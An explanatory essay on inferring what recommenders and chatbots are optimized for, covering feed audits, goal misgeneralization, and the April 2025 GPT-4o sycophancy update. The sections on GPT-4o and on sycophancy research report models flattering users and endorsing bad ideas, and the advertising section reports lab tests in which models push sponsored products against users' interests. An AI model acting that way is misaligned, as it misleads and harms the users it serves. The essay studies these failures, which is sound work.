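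Their proof assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that every method of inferring reward from behaviour needs some model of how behaviour follows from reward. They work out how wrong that model can be before it leads to false conclusions.

### Goals and mistakes

Someone who loses a game of chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can never separate the two. They describe an agent as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour π:

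p(R) = π

An observer sees only how an agent behaves. For any reward, some planner (a procedure that turns a reward into behaviour) would produce that same behaviour, so the behaviour alone can't rule out any reward. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because the planner can fail to maximize the reward in those too.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. If a planner and a reward fit the behaviour, so do the reversed planner and the reversed reward, and describing them adds only two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is fairly complicated, since it has to specify each of the agent's biases. An observer therefore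 has to bring in assumptions about how rational the agent is.

In a ranking system, the weights correspond to the reward, and the prediction model and sorting correspond to the planner. The following example shows two invented feeds ranking the same two posts.

| Post | Feed 1: predicted chance of a reply | Feed 2: predicted satisfaction | Actual satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furious thread about a school | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
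| Photos of a street party | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Feed 1 rewards replies and predicts them accurately. Feed 2 rewards satisfaction but overestimates it for furious posts, perhaps because the people who answer its surveys enjoy arguments. Both feeds put the furious thread first. The first company should change what its feed rewards, whereas the second has a sensible goal and needs a better model. A third feed that aimed to make people miserable, and predicted their misery perfectly, could also put that thread first. People doubt that a company would build such a feed because of what they know about companies, not because of anything they can observe in the feed.

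Feed 2 is plausible, since one platform's predicted survey answers matched real ones only weakly. Either explanation could therefore account for Milli and colleagues' finding that Twitter's ranking favoured political tweets that people didn't want. The weights that Twitter published soon afterwards make the first explanation more likely, because the weight on replies was high.

The theorem is less of an obstacle for software than for people, because a company can compare its model's predictions with what users later said, while nobody can inspect a person's planner separately.

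### What an ordering of items reveals

Suppose now that the predictions are accurate, and that a feed ranks videos by a weighted sum of watch time and satisfaction. Let w be the weight on a minute of watching and s the weight on a point of satisfaction. If video i has mᵢ minutes and qᵢ points, it ranks above video j when

w × (mᵢ − mⱼ) + s × (qᵢ − qⱼ) > 0

Each ordering of two videos therefore gives one inequality on the weights. *The General Stability of Ranking* (Chen and Jagadish, 2026) uses the same inequality to study how far a formula's weights can change before its ranking changes. An outsider can learn only the ratio of w to s, since doubling both leaves the ranking unchanged.

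Here is an invented feed, in the order in which it shows the videos.

| Position | Video | Minutes watched | Satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooking lesson | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | Shocking crashes compilation | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | Match highlights | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | Celebrity rumour | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | Song clip | 3 | 5 |

The lesson ranks above the highlights, so 2w + 2s > 0. The highlights rank above the song, so 3w + 2s > 0. Any positive weights satisfy both inequalities, and so does a zero weight on either measure if the other is positive. Someone who saw only how the feed ranked these three videos therefore couldn't tell whether it maximizes watch time or satisfaction. Even a thousand more videos wouldn't help if the two measures ranked them in the same order.

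The compilation is more informative because people watch it for a long time and don't much like it. It ranks above the highlights, so 4w − 2s > 0, and w is more than half of s. It ranks below the cooking lesson, so −2w + 4s > 0, and w is less than twice s. These two comparisons rule out both pure watch time and pure satisfaction, and they imply that a minute of watch time counts for between half a point and two points of satisfaction in the ranking. The rumour ranks below the highlights, which adds nothing because it requires only that w be less than four times s.

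An auditor could narrow the range by looking for two videos where one has two more minutes and two fewer points than the other. If that one ranks higher, a minute is worth more than a point. Each comparison chosen this way cuts the range substantially, which is why Amin and Singh's experimenter needs so few environments.

### Designing an audit around disagreement

An auditor should first list the objectives the system might have and then, for each pair, look for items the two would rank in opposite orders. A random sample of a feed is a poor place to find such items, since most popular videos are both watched and liked.

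*Uncovering Influence Cookbooks* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2016) presents an audit of this kind for services such as Klout, which ranked social media users by influence and kept the formula secret. The auditor creates several identical profiles, changes each in a different way, for example by adding connections, and watches how their ranks move. In one case, five linked profiles were enough to identify which of five measures of importance a service used. Removing one profile made the test fail because two of the measures then produced the same ranking.

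For formulas that combine several measures, the method relies only on which of two options ranks higher, not by how much. The auditor counts how many repetitions of a weak change match one strong change, then solves a set of linear equations to find the weights. The method can't prove that a measure is absent, because a weight a thousand times smaller than the others might never affect the ranking.

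In real feeds, an auditor usually can't see the predictions, and final rules, such as limits on posts by the same author, can move an item for reasons unrelated to its score. The inequalities may then contradict one another. When no weighted sum can reproduce a ranking, the method in *Synthesizing Scoring Functions for Rankings Using Symbolic Gradient Descent* (2024) searches for weights that put items as close as possible to their observed positions. The auditor also needs to measure satisfaction separately, normally by asking people.

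An audit's result depends as much on which candidate objectives it compares as on its method. If a feed maximizes advertising revenue and longer videos carry more ads, an audit that compares only watch time and satisfaction will wrongly identify watch time as the objective.

### What a model learns from its training

Even a complete record of what engineers trained a system to do may not reveal what it learned. In *goal misgeneralization*, a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the goal it was rewarded for. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained software to play CoinRun, a game that rewards only reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the software still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ran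 past the coin to the end.

The reward was correct, but training contained no case in which "get the coin" and "go right" led to different behaviour. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the software became much better at pursuing it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also traces the problem to training that rarely includes situations separating the true goal from a proxy. An auditor whose sample contains no clickbait has the same problem, since the data fit both goals equally well.

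*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines that failure by behaviour alone, so a system can have it without having anything like a desire. The learned goal can be hard to guess. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then had them choose between 276 pairs of objects. The choices were so consistent that a single score per object predicted the preferred one in about 90 percent of pairs held back from the analysis. Goals learned early in training persisted after a later stage had rewarded something else. Shape usually mattered more than colour, although an agent in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes had chosen by colour 89 percent of the time.

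The distinction between failures of goal and failures of capability adds little for a ranker that only predicts and sorts. Suppose a model has learned to expect long viewing whenever a thumbnail shows a surprised face. Creators notice and put surprised faces on everything, so the model's predictions become too high. The formula still rewards watch time, as its engineers can confirm by reading it. Langosco and colleagues note that the two kinds of failure are hard to separate in models that learn from labelled examples, and "bad prediction" describes this one well enough. Retraining on newer data will probably fix it.

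The distinction matters more for an agent, software that chooses its own actions over time. YouTube's notification policy, which learns by reinforcement which action to take, partly fits that definition. Suppose engineers reward such a policy for visits that leave people satisfied, and nearly everyone who returns during training is satisfied. The policy might learn only to bring people back. It could then be very effective at bringing back a new group of users but leave them annoyed, while someone who knew only what the policy was rewarded for would have expected them to be satisfied.

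### Recovering objectives from data

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover a language model's objective from its outputs. It compares text from models before and after training that rewarded them for being less toxic. The method produces a range of plausible rewards rather than a single best guess, and this range narrowed over five rounds of evidence. The researchers then used the estimates to train the original model again. The first round's estimate was too vague, and the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing repetitive, broken text. Later estimates worked about as well as the true reward.

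This is a success, but under easy conditions. Bou and colleagues already knew the true objective, used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and could compare them with versions from before the training. People outside a social media company rarely have an earlier version of its feed to compare with. On helpfulness, which is harder to define than toxicity, the recovered reward ranked two texts correctly about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

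Guidotti, Patania and colleagues (2025), in *Why am I seeing this?*, tried to recognize a recommender without seeing any recommendations. They used academic co-authorship records as a stand-in for social media and simulated how people would behave under several recommenders, including one that promotes the most popular papers and one that learns from similar users. They then trained models of user behaviour, each assuming a different recommender, and checked which fitted the simulated data best. In most conditions, it was the model that assumed the correct recommender. The exception was a comparison recommender that used information from the future, which no real system could have.

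The paper gives no accuracy figures, and the method can only choose among the recommenders on its list. The method also identifies a recommender's type, not its objective, since engineers can train the same type to predict clicks, purchases or survey answers.

On a real platform, much of what people do may have little to do with the recommender. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) audited a mobile news app using internal logs from January to June 2026, which covered 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks. He separated what users said they wanted from what the app recommended and what they opened. For 77 percent of users, the category they clicked on most was among their stated interests, but the figure was still 62 percent when stated interests were randomly swapped between users.

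Among the clicks Park could compare with that day's recommendations, only 11.3 percent were on articles in the user's recommended list. Lists drawn at random from the same day's recommendations would be expected to match 9.1 percent. About two-thirds of all matched clicks came through headline sections. Anyone who inferred this recommender's objective from clicks would mostly be studying the headlines and the readers' own choices. The logs can't show whether a user saw a recommended article before clicking on it, so the 11.3 percent figure doesn't measure the recommender's influence.

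The choice of record also changes the apparent objective. The largest category made up 37 percent of recommendations but 69 percent of clicks, so the app appears to promote variety fairly strongly when judged by its recommendations, but not when judged by clicks. The gap is partly because people receive many more recommendations than they click on, but clicks were still more concentrated than recommendations after Park corrected for this among users with enough data.

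### Which evidence removes which ambiguity

| Evidence | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Which predicted actions the formula rewards, and in what ratio | Whether the predictions are accurate, and why the company chose those weights |
| Predictions compared with real outcomes | Whether a bad feed comes from its goal or from errors | Which metric the company wants to raise |
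| Deliberate interventions | Which of two signals that usually rise together affects the ranking | Whether the effect is intended |
| Tests in unfamiliar situations | Whether an agent learned the goal it was rewarded for | Situations that nobody tried |
| Launch tests | Which metric the company prefers when two conflict | What a trained model has learned |

Interventions work by breaking a correlation. For example, the nearly transparent ad images on Facebook removed the effect of people's reactions to the pictures and left only the effect of the software's processing of them.

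The arithmetic used for the videos also applies to launch decisions. Suppose a company ships a change that lowers watch time by 1 percent and raises satisfaction by 0.5 percent. If those two metrics decided the matter, the company values a 1 percent gain in satisfaction more than a 2 percent gain in watch time. A similar change that it rejects puts an upper limit on how much it values satisfaction relative to watch time. A change that raises both metrics, as YouTube's notification test did, would ship under almost any weights, so it reveals almost nothing about them. Google's Chrome change was much more revealing because executives expected it to help users but reduce searches. A researcher who can use European law to request only a few of a platform's experiments should ask for those in which the metrics moved in opposite directions.

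## Stated purposes and training signals of chatbots

A chatbot writes its answers instead of choosing them from a list, so it has no ranking formula that could be published or leaked. Companies set its objective in training, first by training a model on text and then by rewarding some answers more than others. These companies have broader missions than the social networks do, and three of the best-known AI companies have almost the same mission.

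### The laboratories' missions

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says its mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence usually means software that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is a public benefit corporation, which means its legal charter includes a social purpose. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for "the long-term benefit of humanity". Google DeepMind aims to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Mark Zuckerberg announced a different aim for Meta in July 2025, when he promised "personal superintelligence" that would help each user pursue their own goals.

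A reader would struggle to match the first three aims to their companies without the names attached, let alone say what each company rewards its chatbot for. Meta's aim is slightly more specific because it implies that users should judge whether the assistant has helped them.

OpenAI has changed the wording of its mission several times. As a nonprofit, it had to describe its mission in a yearly tax return, and *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the versions from 2016 to 2024. The first said OpenAI would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and would openly share its plans. OpenAI dropped the promise to share in 2018. In 2021 it stopped promising to help the world build safe AI and said it would build and deploy the technology itself. It added the word "safely" in 2022, and in the 2024 return it cut nearly all of the statement, leaving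 only the current sentence.

*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the return became public in November 2025. OpenAI had just restructured, leaving its nonprofit foundation with a 26 percent stake in the for-profit company. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who noticed the edit, thinks it signals that profits now matter more to OpenAI than safety. OpenAI said that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". The short version is almost the same as a sentence in OpenAI's 2018 charter, so the edit is weak evidence of a change in priorities, although it did remove the one phrase that an investor might have objected to.

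### How a chatbot gets its objective

A laboratory first *pre-trains* a model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. The training label is whatever word came next, whether the text is a recipe or an insult, so the pre-trained model will readily continue either. Engineers then train it on examples of good answers. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, people or software score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

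For ordinary conversation, the scores usually start with raters who compare pairs of answers. Engineers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the raters' choices. A common version gives each answer a score r such that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, raters should prefer A about 73 percent of the time. The scoring formula doesn't include their reasons, so preferring A because it is right counts the same as preferring it because it is flattering. An AI model can also compare the answers. In mathematics and programming, software can check the answer or run the code without relying on anyone's taste. Laboratories also write principles and have a model grade how well answers follow them.

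OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it combines many training signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and in line with its written principles, and whether users like them. It adds that the signals' "relative weighting" shapes how the model behaves. These weights are a chatbot's closest equivalent to the weights in a ranking formula, and OpenAI has not published them.

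| Where an objective can sit | In a feed | In a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Training label | Clicks, likes, watch time | The next word, then ratings, test results and grades against written principles |
| Weights | On predicted actions | On reward signals |
| Launch test | A/B test | Test questions, safety checks, testers' impressions and an A/B test |
| Company metric | Daily users, revenue | Returning users, subscriptions and, at some companies, ad revenue |

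X applies its ranking weights every time it builds a feed, whereas a chatbot's rewards are used only during training. If OpenAI published its reward weights, outsiders would know what it had rewarded but not exactly what the model had learned, because a model can learn a different goal that earned the same rewards in training.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, behavior that researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations, which together are the most detailed public account of how a chatbot's objective went wrong.

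One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks whether a café serving soggy cereal is a good business idea. The total reward is the main reward plus the weighted thumbs reward.

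| Answer | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total if thumbs count 0.5 | Total if thumbs count 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts that many people want soggy cereal | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| Praises the idea | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.40 |

The candid answer scores higher when the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.5, and the flattering one scores higher at any weight above 0.75, although both rewards still measure the same things. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, their New York Times investigation, that after the real update someone asked ChatGPT this question as a joke and it replied that the idea "has potential".

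*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who was surprised that the company had only now added a thumbs-up reward and wrote that "including thumbs up data at all is risky, imo." OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since people give it to answers that pleased them as well as to answers that helped them.

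### Why the launch test missed it

The update did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, and people in the A/B test liked it. But the A/B test's metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used to train the update. That part of the test could confirm that the training had worked but couldn't reveal a problem with using the ratings as a training signal.

OpenAI also had expert testers talk to the model at length, and some said it "felt" slightly off. The launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the safety checks that could block a launch mostly looked for harm done by malicious users. OpenAI weighed good metrics against a few testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

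Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report a detail missing from both of OpenAI's accounts. Engineers had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful. Four employees said users in the A/B test preferred the answers of one version, HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to keep conversations going, but OpenAI released it on April 25.

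The measures conflicted, and at launch OpenAI put ratings and return visits ahead of its own testers' judgment. Three days later, after loud public complaints, it started to roll the update back, so there were clearly limits to what it would accept to raise those numbers. But it went back to a version from late March, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the last couple of updates, including the March one, as "too sycophant-y". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further.

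Someone who knew only that ChatGPT was a consumer app with rating buttons might well have guessed that OpenAI would use thumbs-up ratings as a training reward, but OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity gave no basis for predicting it.

### Return visits

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how many people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues objected, asking why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure. OpenAI's tax return for 2023, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, still described the company as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A reader relying on that phrase would have missed the change in what OpenAI measured.

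An OpenAI spokeswoman told the newspaper that the company tracks how many people return to ChatGPT, which it takes as a sign that they find it useful. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also confirmed that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly and monthly.

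Finishing a task is a good stated objective for an assistant, and a developer could measure it with a short survey or by checking whether the user asks the same thing again. Return visits are a weaker proxy because they rise both when people find ChatGPT useful and when they become dependent on it. Mark Lanier raised the same problem in court about time spent on Instagram. OpenAI's denial that it aims to increase time spent also does not rule out a goal of more frequent visits, just as Instagram could aim for more sessions without aiming for more minutes.

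OpenAI had some evidence of the risk from a study of ChatGPT's effects that it ran with MIT. The study surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use is therefore a poor sign that someone is thriving, though the study doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely or troubled people may use chatbots more.

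In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI may never have trained a model directly on return visits, but building several versions and releasing the one that users return to most would have a similar effect.

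### How ads entered ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) announced ads for adults in the United States on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that it would put trust and user experience ahead of revenue. It also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It argued that the ads would serve its mission by paying for wider access.

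The ads began on February 9. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company matched them to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier responses to ads, and kept them away from health and politics. People on the free plan could opt out, but then got fewer messages a day. The test began with logged-in users, but by May advertisers in the United States could also reach people who hadn't logged in, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*.

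By the end of August, ChatGPT ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October 21, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and showed ads in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. More than 100,000 advertisers had used the platform, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

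OpenAI sells the ads through an auction that takes relevance into account, and most campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. OpenAI therefore has the same reason Google had to want more commercial queries. The Next Web's *OpenAI is bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries* quotes an OpenAI executive as saying that 20 percent of weekly users show commercial intent. OpenAI could raise that share without changing its answers, for instance by adding shopping features or suggesting follow-up questions about products. Its promise about answers doesn't cover either change, just as Google's statement about unpaid results doesn't cover page layout.

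### Testing the promise about answers

OpenAI says its measures of trust have not declined since the ads began, but it hasn't published them. The Next Web describes the company's privacy claims as stated principles that have not been audited.

Emma Lurie and three colleagues published the first outside audit of ChatGPT's ads in August 2026. Using 91 sock-puppet accounts, they found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads, most of them for consumer goods, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. This finding doesn't show whether ads affect ChatGPT's answers. To test that, researchers could ask the same questions many times from free accounts that see ads and from free accounts that have opted out. Comparing free accounts with paid ones would be less informative because the two may use different models.

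Laboratory tests suggest the promise is worth checking. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models instructions that set a company's interests against the user's. Most models favoured the company in many of these situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83 percent of the time even though it cost almost twice as much, and GPT 5.1 disrupted a purchase 94 percent of the time by bringing up sponsored options. A follow-up, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), reports that a short user request for a table was enough to defeat sponsored recommendations in twelve models.

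These experiments show what models do when the company running them asks them to promote something, which OpenAI says it doesn't do. An ad might still influence an answer if the model can read it. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Adding a clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35 percent to 47.6 percent.

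ChatGPT doesn't show ads near health topics. If an ad appears below an answer the model has already written, the ad can't affect that answer, but it could affect the next one if it stays in the text the model reads. In January, OpenAI said people might soon be able to ask questions about an ad directly, and a model would presumably need to read the ad to answer them.

### Anthropic's pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* pledged that Claude would have no ads, no sponsored links beside conversations and no unrequested product placements. It gave the example of a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look for the cause, while an ad-supported one would also have an incentive to sell the user something.

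Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would create an incentive to get people to use Claude for longer and return more often. This is the best objection to OpenAI's position because it applies even if OpenAI keeps all its promises. But Anthropic's claim that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer" goes too far, because Anthropic earns money from subscriptions and business contracts, and a subscriber who stops coming back will probably cancel. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI, so it had a commercial reason to publicize the difference. It left room to change its mind and promised to explain its reasons if it did. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), which compares companies' policies as of May, lists Claude as free of ads, while Google shows them above, below and, in some countries, within its AI-written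 search summaries.

Both companies cite their missions to defend their advertising policies. OpenAI says that ads widen access to AI, and by August it was describing its mission as "to democratize access to the best AI" (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026)). Anthropic calls wider access "central to our public benefit mission" and says it wants to achieve this without selling users' attention. A reader could not have predicted from the missions alone which company would sell ads. The companies' customers would have been a better guide, since OpenAI had hundreds of millions of non-paying users and Anthropic sold mainly to businesses.

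### Documents that a test can contradict

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published long descriptions of how their models should behave, which are far more specific than a mission statement. OpenAI released the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024) as guidance for the researchers and data labelers who produce training examples. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and says it guides Claude's training.

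No single answer could contradict a mission of benefiting humanity. But OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, and anyone can check for that by asking ChatGPT about a bad business plan. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* points out that such a document also lets outsiders start to tell intended behaviour from side effects. When ChatGPT became flattering in April 2025, they could tell that this was a fault and not a policy. The spec would still have misled anyone who used it to predict ChatGPT's behaviour, because OpenAI had not added a test for sycophancy to its launch process.

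*SpecEval* (2025), by Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' published guidelines, using automatically generated prompts aimed at each statement. The developers' own models judged the answers, on the reasonable view that a chatbot should at least satisfy its developer's rules when that developer's model is the judge. The study found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent. The real gaps could be larger, because a judge trained by the same company may share the chatbot's blind spots.

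Sometimes a company's specification for its model doesn't predict the model's behaviour because the specification itself is flawed. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues gave 12 models questions that forced a choice between two good principles, such as tact and candour. The models' answers diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases, which often pointed to ambiguous or contradictory rules. When two rules conflict, the model's behaviour depends on the company's choice of training examples and rewards, which readers of the specification can't see.

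### Measuring sycophancy since the rollback

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and would block a launch over a model's behaviour even if the A/B results looked good. When it released GPT-5 that August, it reported that in its own test, the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

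*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared how human advisers and 11 models from across the industry responded to people describing something they had done. The models endorsed the person's actions 50 percent more often than the humans did. The companies have since replaced most of those models, so the figure may be out of date.

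The researchers also ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel in their own lives. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that compared the two chatbots by ratings or return visits would therefore have shipped the sycophantic one, unless it also tested for sycophancy and gave that test priority.

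## Whether organisations with different missions optimize different things

OpenAI and Anthropic have almost the same mission but made opposite decisions about advertising. If missions predict what companies optimize, companies with different missions should also behave differently, and a company that rewrites its mission should change what it does. Management researchers have compared companies' statements with their conduct and profits for decades. They haven't studied ranking systems, but their samples include hundreds of firms, whereas there are few large platforms.

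### Statements and conduct

Bartkus and Glassman (2008), in *Do Firms Practice What They Preach?*, compared the content of mission statements with how companies managed their stakeholders, the groups a company affects. Mentioning a social issue, such as the environment or diversity, was associated with a company's behaviour on that issue, but mentioning employees, customers or the community was not associated with how the company treated them. Fewer companies mentioned social issues than stakeholder groups. Bartkus and Glassman suggest that companies name stakeholder groups because they are expected to, while naming an issue reflects a policy decision.

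Technology companies' missions mostly name groups, such as "everyone", "the world's professionals" or customers, so they resemble the statements that predicted nothing.

Penco, Profumo and Tutore (2019) got a more favourable result in *Mission Statements and the Sustainability Communication*. They counted how many of five stakeholder groups each of 193 companies in Italy, France, Spain and Portugal named in its mission. Companies that named more groups had higher social responsibility ratings, but this doesn't show that companies that name customers treat them better. Companies may also get higher ratings partly because they publish a lot about themselves, although Penco and colleagues adjusted for whether a company's website had a sustainability section.

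Employees can often see whether a company lives up to its statements. *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, compared the official values of more than 500 large organizations with 1.2 million reviews on Glassdoor, where people rate their employers. The researchers gave a value more weight if the company listed few others. Innovation counted for 25 percent at Charles Schwab, which listed four values, and for 5 percent at Quicken Loans, which listed 19. The researchers then checked whether companies that stressed a value more than their industry peers did also got more positive comments about it.

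The correlations between the values companies stressed and what employees said in reviews were very weak for all nine values, and four, including the one for customer orientation, were negative. People who post reviews may be unusually unhappy with their employers, but this wouldn't hide a real link unless the bias were stronger at companies that stress a value than at those that don't.

### Statements and profits

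Many studies of mission statements measure financial performance instead of conduct. *Looking for the value of mission statements* (Desmidt, Prinzie and Decramer, 2011) combined 20 years of these studies and found a small positive relation between mission statements and financial performance. The effect size depended heavily on what the studies measured, ranging from about 0.08 to 0.41 across subsets. This is weak evidence about companies' objectives, since a company can ignore its mission and still make money.

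Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015), in *The value of corporate culture*, found that the values companies advertise appear irrelevant to performance. In 2011, 85 percent of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had a section about their culture on their website, and 70 percent advertised integrity or respect. Guiso and colleagues also had survey data from employees at more than 1,000 US firms. Firms tended to be more profitable and productive when employees thought managers were honest and kept their word. So integrity seems to matter to a company's results, but people can't tell from a company's website whether it has integrity.

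Research on employees' sense of purpose supports the same conclusion. *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance* (Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim, 2019) measured purpose at 429 listed companies from 456,666 employees' answers to statements such as "My work has special meaning". Purpose alone had no relation to financial performance. But companies whose employees reported both a strong purpose and clear direction from management later performed better, and a portfolio of their shares earned up to 7.6 percent a year more than its risk would explain. The link came from the answers of middle managers and professional staff, not those of senior executives.

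This is the best result in favour of purpose, and it fits an earlier study of 83 large North American organizations. In *A model of the impact of mission statements on firm performance*, Bart reports that employees behaved differently where the organization was committed to its mission and had aligned its policies with it. Neither finding helps outsiders much, because they can read the mission but usually can't see the policies or ask the middle managers.

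### The companies that signed a new purpose

In August 2019, the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, published a new statement on the purpose of a corporation. In it, 181 chief executives committed themselves to delivering value to all stakeholders, including employees and communities. Since 1997, the association had held that corporations exist principally to serve shareholders.

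Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared the records of 141 listed companies that signed with those of other companies, weighted to match the signatories on characteristics such as size and industry. The signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have broken a federal rule in 2018 or 2020. The gap was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 points for environmental ones. The signatories didn't improve relative to the comparison group after signing.

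Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, studied the same statement and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Signatories had higher environmental and social ratings than other companies, and signing predicted further improvement in how they treated employees and communities. Signatories were also slightly more likely to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

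The two studies disagree mainly because they measure conduct differently. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signatories had better ratings, but they argue that these ratings reflect how much a company discloses rather than how well it complies with the law. Violations are a more direct measure, though they depend on whom regulators inspect, and signatories were no worse on major labour lawsuits. The evidence on leaving Russia is harder to dismiss, because leaving could cost a company money, but the difference in who left was slight for companies that had promised to serve everyone. According to research that Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite, hardly any of the chief executives asked their boards before signing, which suggests that they didn't expect to change much.

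### Recommenders at public broadcasters

Of all large organisations' missions, the BBC's is probably the most likely to produce a different kind of recommender. A Royal Charter requires the BBC to act in the public interest and to "inform, educate and entertain". British households pay for it through a licence fee, so its UK services don't carry advertising.

The BBC built its recommenders differently. As of 2023, data scientists looked for algorithms likely to raise engagement without harming other aims. Editors then compiled a list of difficult material, such as stories with legal risks or distressing content, and scored what a prototype recommended from it. The team adjusted the algorithm and added rules until the scores were high enough. A recommender also had to stay above a quality threshold for several weeks before the public saw it.

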